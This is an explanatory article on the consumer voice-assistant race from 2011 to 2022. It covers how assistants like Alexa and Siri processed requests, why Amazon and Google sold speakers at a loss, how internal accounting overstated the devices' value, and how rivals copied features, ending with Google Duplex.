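# The consumer voice assistant race of 2011–2022 and what it shows about AI competition

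## What are voice assistants, and which companies competed to build them?

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests or carries them out. Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana are the best-known examples. Most people first used one on a phone. After 2014 many used one in a smart speaker, a loudspeaker with microphones and a built-in assistant, such as Amazon's Echo. Between 2011 and 2022 at least nine large companies in the United States, South Korea and China put assistants into phones, computers, speakers, televisions and refrigerators. People used them mostly for small tasks such as setting timers, checking the weather, playing music and controlling lights.

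The research was much older than the products. Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's head scientist, said in Amazon's *How our scientists are making Alexa smarter* that people had worked on conversational AI for close to 50 years. He said the biggest barrier was recognising speech from across a room, when the user is not holding or looking at a device. Siri's ancestor was CALO, an assistant project at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California. According to The Ringer (2016), CALO took typed commands and did not talk, but its owner could show it how to do a task, such as reserving a hotel room, and have it repeat the procedure later. In 2010 Apple bought Siri, a start-up that had come out of SRI. The assistants that reached consumers talked fluently enough but gave their owners almost no way to teach them new tasks.

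### One request, step by step

When someone says to an Echo, "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes," the request goes through the same steps as a question about the weather. Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) describes those steps for the weather question from start to finish.

"Alexa" is the wake word, the word or phrase that a device listens for before it sends speech to the company's servers. The Echo keeps a very short stretch of sound in memory and continuously overwrites it, while several small programs compare that sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word. According to Amazon, no audio leaves the device until one of these programs finds a match or someone presses the button on the speaker.

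Apple's *Hey Siri*, an article by the company's Siri team, explains how such a detector works inside. The phone cuts the incoming sound into slices of about a hundredth of a second. A neural network, a program that learns from examples to turn one set of numbers into another, takes about twenty slices at a time and gives a probability for each of some twenty classes of sound. These are the sounds that make up "Hey Siri", plus silence and other speech. The software then keeps a running score:

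F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

F(i, t) is the best total so far for a speaker who has reached the i-th sound of the phrase at moment t. The term q(i, t) measures how well the audio at that moment fits that sound. The terms s and m adjust the total for staying on one sound or moving to the next, and Apple set them based on how long people usually hold each sound. The total for the last sound is high only when the right sounds arrived in the right order at a plausible pace, and Siri starts if that total passes a threshold.

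If Apple sets the threshold high, the phone ignores some people who did say the phrase, and if Apple sets it low, a podcast or a remark to somebody else can start the phone up. An accidental activation is a recording that starts because the device mistook other speech or noise for its wake word. A larger neural network makes both errors rarer, but it needs more processing power and battery. On the iPhone, Apple ran a small network all day on a low-power chip, which woke the main processor to check possible matches with a larger network. Apple tested the detector on thousands of hours of recordings because it was trying to measure false alarms as rare as one a week. Even at that rate, ten million devices would produce more than a million false alarms a day.

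When the Echo detects "Alexa", its light ring turns blue and it streams audio to Amazon's servers, starting a fraction of a second before the wake word. The servers then check for the wake word again with more demanding software and stop processing if they cannot confirm it. Apple's servers also check again after receiving the audio. If the main speech recogniser detects "Hey Seriously" instead of "Hey Siri", it signals the phone to go back to sleep.

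Speech recognition software on the servers then transcribes the audio into several candidate sentences, each with a confidence score. For Amazon's example question about the weather in Menlo Park, the candidates include a sensible sentence and others such as "watt is the whether in men lo park". The system passes on the candidate with the highest score. Meanwhile, the servers estimate when the speaker has finished and close the audio stream.

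The software next matches the text to a command by sorting the sentence into a category, which engineers call an intent, and picking out the details, which they call slots. For the kitchen request, the intent is to set a timer, and the one slot, the duration, holds "ten minutes". *Snips Voice Platform* (2018), a paper on a system for building assistants, gives the example of turning on a light, where the intent is SwitchLightOn and the room slot holds "kitchen". If the user leaves out a detail, the assistant asks a stock question. When someone says only "Alexa, set the timer", the Echo replies "Timer for how long?" and reopens the audio stream for the answer.

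Amazon's servers pass the completed command to a skill, a voice app that runs inside the assistant. Amazon wrote some skills, and outside developers wrote most of the rest. The skill carries out the command, such as starting a countdown or fetching a forecast for the right postcode, and writes the answer as text. Speech synthesis software turns that text into audio, and the Echo plays it and goes back to listening for its wake word.

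Nearly all of this took place in data centres. Apple put most of Siri there too, including the main speech recogniser and the interpretation of the request. Later devices did some of the work in the home. CNN reported that newer Echos had their own processor, which helped transcribe speech and shortened the wait.

### Why the list of requests was finite

An assistant of this kind, called a command-and-control assistant, matches each request to one of a fixed list of commands. All the main ones worked this way before 2023. The matching step limits what they can do. *Spoken Language Understanding for Conversational AI* (2022), an overview of the research, describes this step, intent detection, as assigning the entire sentence to one of a finite set of classes. A request for a ten-minute timer fits one of these classes, but a request to time the rice, the beans and the fish so that all three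 are ready at seven probably does not, even if the software transcribes it correctly. The assistant then either responds with an apology or carries out whichever command on its list scored highest.

Adding an ability to the list took human work. In the most detailed account, *Just ASK*, the Amazon engineers Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2017) compare a recognised request to a function call in a computer program, with the intent as the function and the slots as its parameters. A developer therefore has to write the function for each new ability, which means naming the intents, defining what kinds of value each slot can hold, supplying sample sentences that a user might say, and building a web service that does the job and returns a reply. The sample sentences matter a great deal because a developer starting out has no recordings of real users to learn from. Amazon supplied ready-made intents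 and slot types to help, and its software could generalise somewhat from a few examples, but only to other ways of asking for the same thing.

At first, Amazon's own language specialists added Alexa's voice features, but demand from the company's engineering teams "far outstripped the pace" at which they could do so, Kumar and colleagues write. Amazon then created the Alexa Skills Kit, a set of tools that let other teams, and later outside developers, build abilities, called skills, without knowing anything about speech recognition. By November 2017, developers had used it to release more than 25,000 skills. Google and Microsoft launched similar kits within a year of Amazon's.

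The kit spread the manual work across thousands of developers but did not remove it, and it created a difficulty for users. Amazon isolated skills from one another so that a bad one could not disrupt Alexa's built-in functions. Users generally had to enable a skill and then ask for it by name, as in "What is trending on Twitter", and they could not use Alexa's own functions while it was running. Kumar and colleagues concede that this made skills harder to access and conversation less natural. They also describe a later fix, in which Alexa suggested a skill when none of its own commands matched the request.

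Amazon expanded the Echo's abilities feature by feature. According to Amazon (2015), the speaker could at launch play music from four services, read out news, weather and Wikipedia entries, set timers and alarms, and keep shopping and to-do lists. Over the next seven months Amazon added support for two makes of home-automation equipment, the music service Pandora, audiobooks, Google's calendar, repeat orders of household goods, traffic reports and sports results. The sports results covered six American leagues and competitions, "with others coming soon", and traffic reports worked only for people who had saved their work address in the settings.

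Machine learning was used at every stage of these systems, so it is easy to miss how much was done by hand. The companies' data mostly improved the recognition of requests already on the list. Some of that improvement depended on human review, in which employees or contractors listen to users' recordings and label them. Amazon's Prasad said that learning from such labels was still the most powerful method, but that his team could not produce them fast enough to rely on it. One advantage of the design was that a timer command either ran or failed, and an engineer could find out why. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. They accept almost any request and are much harder to predict.

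### What each company already sold

Each competitor added a voice assistant to a business it already had, and those businesses differed a great deal.

Apple, which sold phones, introduced Siri as a feature of the iPhone 4S, and anyone who wanted it had to buy that model. Owners of the two previous iPhones could download the rest of the new operating system for free (Apple, 2011). Apple labelled Siri a beta, meaning an unfinished test version, which was unusual for a headline feature.

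Google had its search engine, the advertising that paid for it, and Android, the operating system on most other companies' smartphones. Google's *Android @ I/O* reported more than 400 million activated Android devices in June 2012, when the company announced Google Now. Google Now mainly showed cards with information the user might need next, such as the traffic before a commute, and launched with a faster voice search that could speak its answers. Four years later, Google replaced it with Google Assistant, which could hold a two-way conversation. In *I/O*, a post for the developer conference where Google unveiled the Assistant, Sundar Pichai (2016) called the mobile phone the remote control for people's daily lives. That October, Google presented the Assistant as its way into a period when people would use computers everywhere, at home and in the car as well as on the phone.

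Microsoft launched its assistant, Cortana, on Windows phones, which had a small share of the phone market. It brought Cortana to PCs, where Windows was dominant, with Windows 10 in 2015. Microsoft built the assistant on its search engine, Bing, and named it after a character in its Halo video games. It billed Cortana as "the world's first truly personal digital assistant", though Siri had launched two and a half years earlier.

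Amazon was a retailer whose own smartphone, released in the summer of 2014, had sold badly. Because it could not reach customers through their phones, it built a speaker for their homes. Lorenzetti (2014), in *Forget Siri, Amazon now brings you Alexa*, reported a price of $199, or $99 for members of Prime, Amazon's subscription programme. From early on, owners could reorder household goods by voice, and Amazon would charge their default payment card.

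Samsung made phones, televisions and kitchen appliances. Its phones ran Google's Android, so Samsung was competing with a supplier whose assistant would be on the same phones. Its first assistant, S Voice, came out in 2012. In October 2016 Samsung bought Viv Labs, a company founded by Siri's original developers, and the next year it replaced S Voice with Bixby.

Facebook had more than two billion users but no phone, computer or operating system of its own. It entered late, in 2018, with Portal, a video-calling screen that offered Amazon's Alexa alongside Facebook's own simple voice commands. The contest in China was largely separate because Amazon and Google did not offer their assistants there. The search company Baidu, the online retailer Alibaba and the phone and appliance maker Xiaomi all entered in 2017, with businesses much like those of Google, Amazon and Samsung respectively.

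### The launches in order

| Product | Company | Announced | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | Apple | 4 October 2011 | 14 October 2011, as a beta on the iPhone 4S |
| Google Now | Google | 27 June 2012 | July 2012, with Android 4.1 |
| Cortana | Microsoft | 2 April 2014 | 2014, as a US beta on Windows Phone 8.1 |
| Echo, with Alexa | Amazon | 6 November 2014 | By invitation at first; orders open to all US customers from 23 June 2015 |
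| Google Assistant | Google | 18 May 2016 | Later in 2016, first in a messaging app |
| Google Home | Google | 18 May 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Bixby | Samsung | March 2017 | 21 April 2017, on the Galaxy S8 |
| HomePod, with Siri | Apple | 5 June 2017 | 9 February 2018 |

Some accounts mix up these dates. Fortune, for example, says Google's Assistant came out a few years before Alexa, but the earlier product was Google Now. The Echo's release date depends on whether one counts its first seven months, when customers needed an invitation to buy one.

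Imitation only partly explains the phone assistants in the table. Microsoft's speech team began work on Cortana in 2009, two years before Siri went on sale, so Siri cannot have been the source of the idea, though it may have affected when Microsoft launched Cortana and how it described the product. Imitation explains the speakers better. Google Home went on sale for $129 two years after the Echo's launch, and Android Authority's *Google Home is official* (2016) called it Google's answer to the Echo. Apple had a working assistant before Amazon did, but didn't put it in a speaker until more than three years after the Echo's launch. Fortune, writing when Amazon had sold some 47 million Echos, credited their success with setting off "a fevered race" for the smart home.

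Amazon's Echo became a loss leader, a product that a company sells at or below cost in the hope of profiting from later sales. Amazon lost billions of dollars on it. The classic example of a loss leader is a cheap printer that needs expensive ink. A shakeout is the phase of an industry in which many competitors leave and few remain. The shakeout among voice assistants started around 2019, as Microsoft began to remove Cortana from one product after another.

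Because this race is over, people can answer questions about it that they can only guess at for a race still under way. These include which features companies shipped because a rival had them or soon would, what rivalry led companies to withhold, how long each company kept funding an assistant that earned little, and why it eventually stopped. In 2019 the public learned that strangers had been listening to some of the assistants' recordings, and within four years most of the competitors had cut back or left. Whether the scandal or the lack of revenue caused this matters to anyone who expects one or the other to slow the current competition in AI.

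## Why did companies spend billions before they had a way to earn them back?

Nearly all the companies in the race expected an assistant to increase or protect income from their other businesses rather than earn money on its own. Many of their managers also believed that whoever gained the most users early would be very hard to catch. Most of the evidence concerns Amazon. Some of it comes from internal documents that reached the press in 2024, and some from *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), a report by the staff of the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee that also includes a few internal Google messages. Apple's spending is easier to explain, since it made a profit on each iPhone and could treat Siri as part of the cost of making the phone.

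### Cheap speakers and later purchases

In July 2016 Dave Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, told a conference that Amazon sold its hardware "effectively at cost" and made a small profit whenever the owner later bought something, such as an audiobook, an e-book or other shopping (transcript in Fortune, *The Exec Behind Amazon's Alexa*, 2016). Limp presented this as fair, saying that Amazon did not deserve to profit from a customer who took an Echo home, disliked it and put it in a drawer.

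Amazon had worked this way with the Kindle, its e-reader, which made sense because an e-reader is useless without books and Amazon sells books. But an Echo owner can set a timer without buying anything more from Amazon. Limp expected a broader benefit, saying that people who bought a device from Amazon generally went on to "buy more blue jeans", as well as dresses and shoes. More than 1,000 people were already working on Alexa when an audience member asked him whether the Echo in particular had this effect. Limp answered that it was probably too early to tell, because Amazon had introduced voice shopping on the Echo only about a week before, though he had seen a rise in audiobook purchases.

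Amazon's plan depended on how much more people bought because they owned the speaker, which is much harder to measure than how much they bought in total. People who buy Amazon's devices are often keen Amazon customers already, so a speaker owner who bought blue jeans from Amazon might have bought them anyway.

Shopping was not the original motive, or at least not the only one. Brad Stone, who has written two books about Amazon, told WBUR (2021) that the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, had the idea in late 2010 while looking for a way to exploit Amazon's lead in cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power in data centres. Limp's account is similar. Amazon had asked its teams to imagine unlimited storage and computing power, and the Echo team proposed a small, simple device, with the hard computing done in the data centre. Their model was the talking computer on the spaceship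 in *Star Trek*, which Limp said would take "years and years" to achieve.

### Owning the next way onto the internet

A platform is a product that other businesses have to build on or pass through to reach their customers. Apple's App Store shows how valuable a platform can be. According to Rev's *Big Tech Antitrust Hearing Full Transcript July 29* (2020), Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told a congressional hearing in July 2020 that 84 per cent of apps paid Apple nothing and the others paid 15 or 30 per cent commission. Amazon had tried to gain a position like Apple's with the Fire Phone, a smartphone that failed. Limp said that Amazon started it at about the same time as the Echo and called the two projects "equally big risks".

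Limp told the 2016 audience that Alexa was a platform "for sure", and Amazon treated it as one. It let other manufacturers build Alexa into their products for free. Its finance chief said on an earnings call that the emphasis was on extending Alexa's reach and making it more useful. By September 2019, 85,000 products worked with Alexa.

The House Judiciary Committee's staff drew on a Google document from March 2017, four months after Google Home went on sale, to describe how the owner of a voice assistant could make money. The owner could steer users towards its own shop, search engine or entertainment. It could also charge developers to have the assistant recommend their app for a given command, and take a share of what people paid for premium content in its store of voice apps.

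These plans relied on the fact that a speaker without a screen reads out one product and offers to continue, while a web page can show dozens at once. The company behind the speaker therefore has great influence over what people buy. The consulting firm Bain found in 2017 that, in categories where Amazon sold its own brand, Alexa recommended that brand 17 per cent of the time, although it made up only about 2 per cent of the volume sold. If many people had started shopping by voice, this influence would have been very valuable.

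### Keeping a rival out

Smart speakers attracted newcomers for the same reason they alarmed companies that already made money from people's searches or shopping. Patrick Spence was chief executive of Sonos, which made wireless speakers that carried both Alexa and Google Assistant. In *Written Testimony of Patrick Spence* (2020), he told the House subcommittee that smart speakers were both a threat and an opportunity for Google and Amazon. The threat was that somebody else would control the speakers and "might stand between those companies and their customer base". In *Responses for the Record* (2020), its written answers to the subcommittee, Sonos added that personal computers had ended IBM's dominance in mainframes, the large central computers that businesses used before them, and that smartphones had ended Microsoft's dominance in personal computers. Large companies had reason to fear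 that speakers would end their dominance too.

Sonos competed with both Amazon and Google and was suing Google over patents, so it was not a neutral judge of their motives, but its reading fits what they did. Google had the most to defend. If people began asking an Amazon speaker their questions, Google would lose those searches and the ads shown beside the answers. It seems to have followed Amazon with a similar product mainly to defend that business. Amazon had no position in phones to protect and was mostly on the attack, though as a retailer it had reason to worry that a Google speaker would send customers elsewhere. Samsung probably had a defensive reason to build Bixby too, because its phones would otherwise have had only Google's assistant.

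Spending to protect an existing business can be rational even when the new product earns nothing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company earns $50 billion a year from search and thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that a rival's speaker will take a fifth of it. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × $50 billion, or $500 million a year. If building its own speaker would remove that risk, the company could spend anything less than $500 million a year on it and expect to be better off, even if the speaker earned nothing.

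A company that spends to prevent a loss has trouble knowing when to stop, because it cannot observe the loss it prevented. A speaker that never earns anything looks the same whether it held off a dangerous rival or guarded against a threat that did not exist. When two companies spend this way, each also gives the other more reason to continue. In this case the threat was smaller than it looked, since people did little searching or shopping on their speakers.

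### Did more users make a better assistant?

Amazon also believed that Alexa would improve as more people used it. Limp said in 2016 that it was "training itself in the cloud constantly" and would work better with more use, and Fortune (2017) reported that Amazon made much the same pitch to developers. The argument is that more users produce more recordings, which help reduce mistakes, which attracts more users. If that effect is strong, latecomers can never catch up, and a company should be willing to lose a lot of money on early sales.

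The House Judiciary Committee's staff accepted this argument. They cited two law professors, Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi, who called the effect "learning-by-doing". The staff described the number of users generating data as arguably the most important asset in AI and listed it among the obstacles that kept new competitors out.

Recordings from real homes helped improve speech recognition. Toni Reid, an Amazon executive who worked on Alexa, told Fortune (2018) that the company used Alexa's data to improve the speech technology and its understanding of what customers wanted, and for "nothing else." She was trying to reassure people about privacy, but her answer also suggests how narrow the benefit was. An assistant that already recognises nearly every timer request correctly gains little from another million of them. Amazon also could not label its recordings fast enough to make the best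 use of them.

More recordings did not give assistants new abilities either, because people still had to build each ability by hand. The advance that let assistants handle almost any request came from language models, which learn mostly from written text. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022, had never sold a speaker. By 2024 Amazon had been collecting speech from people's homes for a decade, yet according to Fortune (2024) it missed at least three target dates that year for announcing a version of Alexa built on a language model. When teams within the Alexa division gave the new model extra training for their own purposes, its overall performance sometimes got worse. The delays may have had many causes and do not prove that the recordings were worthless, but they show that a long lead in voice data did not produce a lead in conversation, the ability that mattered most.

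Spence described a different use for the data, telling Congress that Google and Amazon could make money by feeding household information into their existing businesses. Amazon wanted such information. The House staff cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon had said it would let Vivint, a maker of smart-home equipment, stay on the Echo only if Vivint handed over data from all its devices in the homes of customers who used the two together. It is much less clear that the information paid for itself. Former employees later said the devices team claimed credit for income from subscriptions, music and shopping, but they didn't mention household data. This is weak evidence because Amazon might have recorded such income elsewhere, though a team trying to justify its budget would have had good reason to claim it.

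### What Amazon lost

Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021, including more than $5 billion in 2018 and more than $6 billion in 2019. The Wall Street Journal reported these figures in July 2024, based on internal Amazon documents and interviews with people who knew the business (republished in full by Kanebridge News as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*). The Journal could not establish the losses for earlier or later years, but Fortune (2022), writing as Amazon began to lay off staff, cited losses of more than $5 billion a year.

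The $25 billion loss covers all of Amazon's devices, including Kindles, Fire TV streaming sticks, and doorbell cameras, though many retellings treat it as the cost of Alexa. Pixel Envy's *WSJ*, a commentary on the investigation, points out that nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of it belongs to Alexa. Alexa's share could be large. The Journal described the Kindle and the Ring doorbell as profitable, and if they made money in those years, the other products together lost more than $25 billion. But those products also included a fitness tracker, a video-game service, and a household robot called Astro, which cost more than $1 billion to develop.

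Staff numbers are a better measure of Amazon's growing commitment to Alexa itself. Alexa had 1,000 staff in 2016. By October 2021 it had "well over 10,000", Limp said in The Verge's *How Amazon runs Alexa, with Dave Limp* (2021). The devices business as a whole employed more than 15,000 people at its largest.

No deadline for profit limited this growth. A former devices executive told the Journal that in those years the team "didn't have to have a profit timeline" when it launched a product. It had to get the system into people's homes, and the money would come later. Limp still described a long horizon in 2021, when he told The Verge that building the *Star Trek* computer would take several years, if not decades. On that timescale, one year of bad sales was little evidence against the plan.

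### Downstream impact

Amazon had an internal measure, called downstream impact, of whether its devices were worth the money. It is the company's estimate of what customers spend elsewhere at Amazon because they own a given product. A team of economists, one of whom later won a Nobel prize, developed it in 2011, and Amazon used it for Prime, video and music as well as devices.

To value a device, Amazon first adds up what it earns or loses on the device itself. It then looks at what buyers later spend elsewhere at Amazon and estimates how much of that spending to attribute to the device. The team that made the device gets credit for that amount and can set it against the loss. This makes sense for the Kindle. E-books belong to Amazon's books business, but people buy them because they have a Kindle, so leaving them out would understate the Kindle team's results.

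The Echo estimate involved far more guesswork, and the people making it had a reason to want a high number. Former employees said that the devices team used the top of the estimated range when it pitched to senior managers. Several teams could also claim the same money. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, the Echo and Fire TV teams could each take credit for part of the Prime subscription, and apparently no rule stopped their combined claims from exceeding what the customer had paid.

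In this invented example, a household buys an Echo, on which Amazon loses $30 after paying for parts, servers and a share of the staff, and a Fire TV stick, on which it loses $20. The household then joins Prime, and Amazon makes a $40 profit on the membership. The Echo team estimates that its speaker accounts for $35 of that profit, and the Fire TV team estimates the same for its stick.

| | Echo team's figures | Fire TV team's figures | The two teams added together | Amazon's actual result |
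|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the device | −$30 | −$20 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Profit from Prime | +$35 | +$35 | +$70 | +$40 |
| Total | +$5 | +$15 | +$20 | −$10 |

Each team can show its managers a profit, and neither has made an obvious mistake, because either device might well have persuaded the household to join. But the teams' figures together count the $40 profit as $70, so they show a $20 gain when Amazon has actually lost $10.

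With a million such households, the teams would report a gain of $20 million while Amazon lost $10 million, and a manager who trusted the reports would try to sell to more of them, increasing the loss. The error is larger if the household would have joined Prime without either device, because then the devices brought in nothing and Amazon lost the full $50 on them. The Journal's sources also said that teams claimed revenue. Amazon spends much of its revenue on films, music rights and deliveries, so a team that counted revenue as profit would overstate its contribution even without double counting.

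A former longtime Echo employee called downstream impact "the golden thing that kept us all afloat". Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive in 2021, often asked managers to show how they would make a profit without counting it. Amazon defends the general idea. It told GeekWire that it judges its businesses partly by how they help each other grow, and that its devices division had built numerous profitable businesses. It also told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the speaker to shop, but would not say how much they bought or how often. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said the amounts were not significant.

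### The price contest with Google

Amazon and Google kept cutting prices because they believed early users were worth paying for. A former member of the Echo team told the Journal that they constantly checked Google's prices, and that colleagues asked one another whether they were trying to "race Google to the bottom". Amazon sometimes gave speakers away in promotions. During Prime Day, its annual sale, in 2019, it sold the third-generation Echo Dot, the small version of the speaker, for $22. An outside estimate put the cost of the parts at $37.68, before assembly, delivery or the salaries of the people who ran Alexa.

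Google also found it hard to compete. In a November 2018 email that House staff published, a Google employee compared competing with Amazon in smart speakers to "fighting a shark on a surfboard". The employee wrote that Google's product was hard to tell apart from Amazon's and that Google was at a disadvantage in selling it. Amazon owned the biggest online shop in the United States, whereas Google depended much more on retailers that kept part of the price. Other Google messages described device makers as having a built-in reason to support Alexa, since Amazon "will pull you from their store if you don't support it".

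At the July 2020 hearing, Representative Jamie Raskin asked Bezos whether Amazon priced the Echo below cost. Bezos replied "Not its list price", according to the technology news site Thurrott (Rev's transcript is garbled at this point). He added that the Echo was often on promotion and that the promotional price "may be below cost, yes". Other research that the House staff cited found Echo products on sale as often as at full price, so Amazon may have been selling them below cost much of the time.

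Raskin then asked whether the smart home was a winner-take-all market. Bezos said it was not, and that he wanted speakers to respond to several companies' wake words. Raskin reminded him that when Amazon was considering buying the doorbell maker Ring, he had written that it was "buying market position, not technology". If customers could easily switch, Raskin asked, why was position so valuable? Bezos replied that it is valuable in almost any business. That is true, but it does not explain selling speakers for less than their parts cost. A company does that if it expects the customers it gains now to be hard for others to win later.

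Sonos told a congressional subcommittee that only a handful of companies could afford to sell speakers as loss leaders. It said it could not, because speakers were its whole business and it had to make its profit on them. Amazon and Google could cover such losses from other businesses. In the first quarter of 2020, Amazon's cloud division brought in 13.5 per cent of the company's revenue and 77 per cent of its operating income. Several competitors told the subcommittee that Amazon used these profits to subsidise its other businesses. Amazon had instructed its staff to call this a "myth", but it did not give the subcommittee the figures needed to check the claim.

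After the hearing, Spence said that Amazon's pricing was predatory and illegal. The House staff also called it predatory, but they used the word broadly, for any below-cost price by a dominant company that harms competition. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a company suing over predatory pricing in American courts has also had to show that its rival was likely to recover the losses later by charging higher prices. Sonos would have found that hard to prove about a business that went on losing billions. Sonos was also growing. Spence told Congress that its revenue was about $1.3 billion a year and that revenue and profit had been rising by double digits for several years. The pricing probably did more harm to companies that never started than to Sonos. Several makers of smart-home devices told the subcommittee that it was nearly impossible to compete with Amazon's bundles and steep discounts,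 and Spence said that investors were avoiding start-ups in markets close to those of the largest companies.

### Was it a reasonable bet?

In *Amazon Devices Did Not Fail Due to DSI*, a reply to the Journal, the analyst firm Techsponential disputes the idea that an accounting measure misled Amazon. It argues that Amazon was betting on owning a new computing platform. If voice had become one, Amazon could have earned money from it many times over through app commissions, advertising, subscriptions and sales. Amazon could afford to lose the bet, and it had won a similar one by renting out its computing infrastructure. Techsponential adds that downstream impact was real, because people who use an Echo regularly are more likely to use Prime services, and Prime members spend much more at Amazon. But that impact was never going to be large enough to pay for devices that Amazon sold at no profit.

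On this view, selling an Echo Dot for $19.99 to draw buyers away from Google's small speaker made sense while Amazon was trying to establish the platform, and it helped Amazon gain a large lead. But once it was clear that the platform would not make money, Amazon should have raised its prices until each speaker made a profit, even if that meant selling fewer. Techsponential suggests that at $99 it would not matter if people used an Echo Dot only for free timers and jokes.

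The first half of this argument is persuasive. In 2014 nobody knew whether people would shop and search by voice, and the possible payoff was enormous. The advice to change course is also sound, but Amazon had made it hard to tell when to do so. It had set no deadline for making a profit, and its teams' own estimates could show a gain while the company lost money.

Charging more for speakers might not have covered Amazon's costs. If each of the 10,000 people working on Alexa cost $200,000 a year, which is a reasonable guess, the total would be $2 billion a year. At $99 a speaker, with parts costing about $38, Amazon would have had roughly $60 left from each sale. To cover the staff alone, it would have needed to sell more than 33 million speakers a year at five times the price that had been attracting customers.

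## Which capabilities did rivalry bring to market, and which did it block?

Amazon and Google matched each other's features and prices. Their rivalry brought to market small speakers that could hear a person across a room, and lamps, locks and thermostats that people could control through them. But each company also wanted its assistant to be the only one in the house, which is probably why people could not buy a speaker that responded to both "Alexa" and "Hey Google", although Sonos had built one.

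### How fast rivals matched each other

| Feature | First to sell it | Rivals that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker that hears a person across a room | Amazon Echo, November 2014 | Google Home, November 2016; Apple HomePod, February 2018 |
| Small, cheap speaker | Amazon Echo Dot, March 2016 | Google Home Mini, October 2017; Apple HomePod mini, November 2020 |
| Telling the voices of a household apart | Google, April 2017 | Amazon, October 2017 |
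| Phone calls from the speaker | Amazon, May 2017 | Google, August 2017 |
| Speaker with a screen | Amazon Echo Show, June 2017 | Google Home Hub, October 2018 |

Rivals took 16 months or more to match new hardware, but only three to six months to match new software. Similar launch dates do not always mean copying. Amazon switched on calls between Echos on 9 May 2017, and Google announced calls from Google Home eight days later, so Google must already have been working on them. Each company probably expected the other to offer calling soon, and expecting a rival's launch can speed up development as much as the launch itself.

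Of these features, the ability to hear across a room most changed how people used assistants. Siri reached Europe in 2011, but many companies told the European Commission, the European Union's executive and competition authority, that people only really began using voice assistants when the Echo, Google Home and HomePod arrived. Their answers are in the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2022), the fullest record of the Commission's 2020–2022 inquiry into internet-connected consumer devices.

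Competition explains the spread of languages less well. In the second half of 2020, Google Assistant and Siri each worked in roughly 20 to 30 languages, Alexa in 15 and Bixby in 8. Google and Apple had phones in use in almost every country, whereas Amazon mainly needed the languages of the countries where it sold speakers. The European Commission asked companies that run assistants to rate 15 factors that might win users, and language availability came second from last.

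The effect of rivalry is clearer in the links between assistants and other makers' appliances. Most lamps and thermostats have no microphone, so an assistant on a speaker or phone passes commands to them, an arrangement the industry calls "works with". Google told the Commission in 2021 that its Assistant worked with more than 50,000 devices from over 10,000 brands, and Alexa had already worked with more devices than that in 2019. Around two thirds of the appliance makers that answered the Commission supported more than one assistant. People who bought a smart lamp therefore seldom had to check whether it worked with their speaker, and a company with the only assistant would have had less reason to seek out so many manufacturers.

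### What the advertised numbers measured

Companies that run assistants told the European Commission that quality mattered most in winning users, with brand reputation second. But quality is hard to advertise, so the companies mostly published counts of skills, compatible products and devices.

The number of skills had little to do with how most people used smart speakers. Sonos told Congress that, across several independent studies, the most common uses were listening to music, setting alarms and checking the weather. The Echo could do all three before any outside developer had written a skill.

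Counts of devices could mislead even more. The House Judiciary Committee's staff cited a consulting firm's estimate that companies shipped 1.1 billion products with a virtual assistant in 2019. Siri was on 35 per cent of them, Microsoft's Cortana on 22 per cent, Google Assistant on 9 per cent and Alexa on 4 per cent. Cortana ranked far ahead of Alexa only because it came with Windows, and the staff noted that people in the industry did not generally regard it as a voice assistant platform. In the American smart speaker market, by contrast, Amazon had 61.1 per cent in January 2019, Google 23.8 per cent, Apple 2.7 per cent and Sonos 2.2 per cent.

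Amazon announced in January 2020 that customers had "hundreds of millions" of devices with Alexa and spoke to it "billions of times each week". It gave no exact figures, but two billion requests across 200 million devices would average ten per device a week, or one to two a day. Amazon also said that people used Alexa to control their homes hundreds of millions of times a week, perhaps a tenth of all requests. Most assistant providers told the European Commission that the largest share of their monthly users spoke to the assistant on the provider's own devices. Putting Alexa or Google Assistant into other manufacturers' products seems to have increased the number of devices much more than it increased use.

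In 2019 Loup Ventures, an American investment firm, put 800 questions to each of the main phone assistants. Google Assistant answered about 93 per cent correctly, Siri 83 per cent and Alexa 80 per cent. The test measured a useful ability, and scores had risen from year to year. But Amazon, whose assistant scored lowest of the three, sold the most speakers in the United States. Better answers to factual questions made little difference to someone who wanted a timer and some music.

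Amazon and Google both told the Commission that people used assistants much less than other ways of controlling their devices, phones above all. They had an interest in saying so, since a regulator is less likely to act against a product that matters little. But makers of smart-home devices also reported that their customers used phone apps more often than voice, although several pointed out that they had added voice control only recently.

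### Google Duplex

Google Duplex, a Google Assistant feature that phones businesses on a user's behalf, was the most ambitious thing any of the companies showed during the race. In May 2018 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played a recording at the company's developer conference of Duplex calling a hair salon to make an appointment. The computer voice hesitated and said "um", and the receptionist did not realise she was talking to a machine.

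*Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), Google's announcement of the system, explains how it works. Like Alexa, Duplex transcribes speech and reads its replies aloud. It produces each reply with a recurrent neural network, a program that reads a sequence while keeping a running memory of what came before. The network combines the transcript with features of the sound, the conversation so far and the details of the booking. The memory is essential because the meaning of a phrase can depend on something said several sentences earlier. In a call to a restaurant, "OK for 4" may mean four people or four o'clock.

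Much of the work went into timing. People expect an instant reply to a simple "hello?", so the system skipped the main network and used a rougher method that answered in under a tenth of a second. Google found that a longer pause sometimes sounded more natural after a complicated sentence. The system also filled pauses with "um" while it was still processing, as people do.

Duplex did not use the fixed list of commands that limited Alexa and Siri, but Leviathan and Matias wrote that it could converse only in narrow areas in which Google had trained it deeply. Google trained the part that understood speech separately for each task. For each new area, experienced operators listened to live calls and stepped in when necessary until the system was good enough to work alone. Adding an ability to Duplex therefore took a lot of human work, much as adding one to Alexa did.

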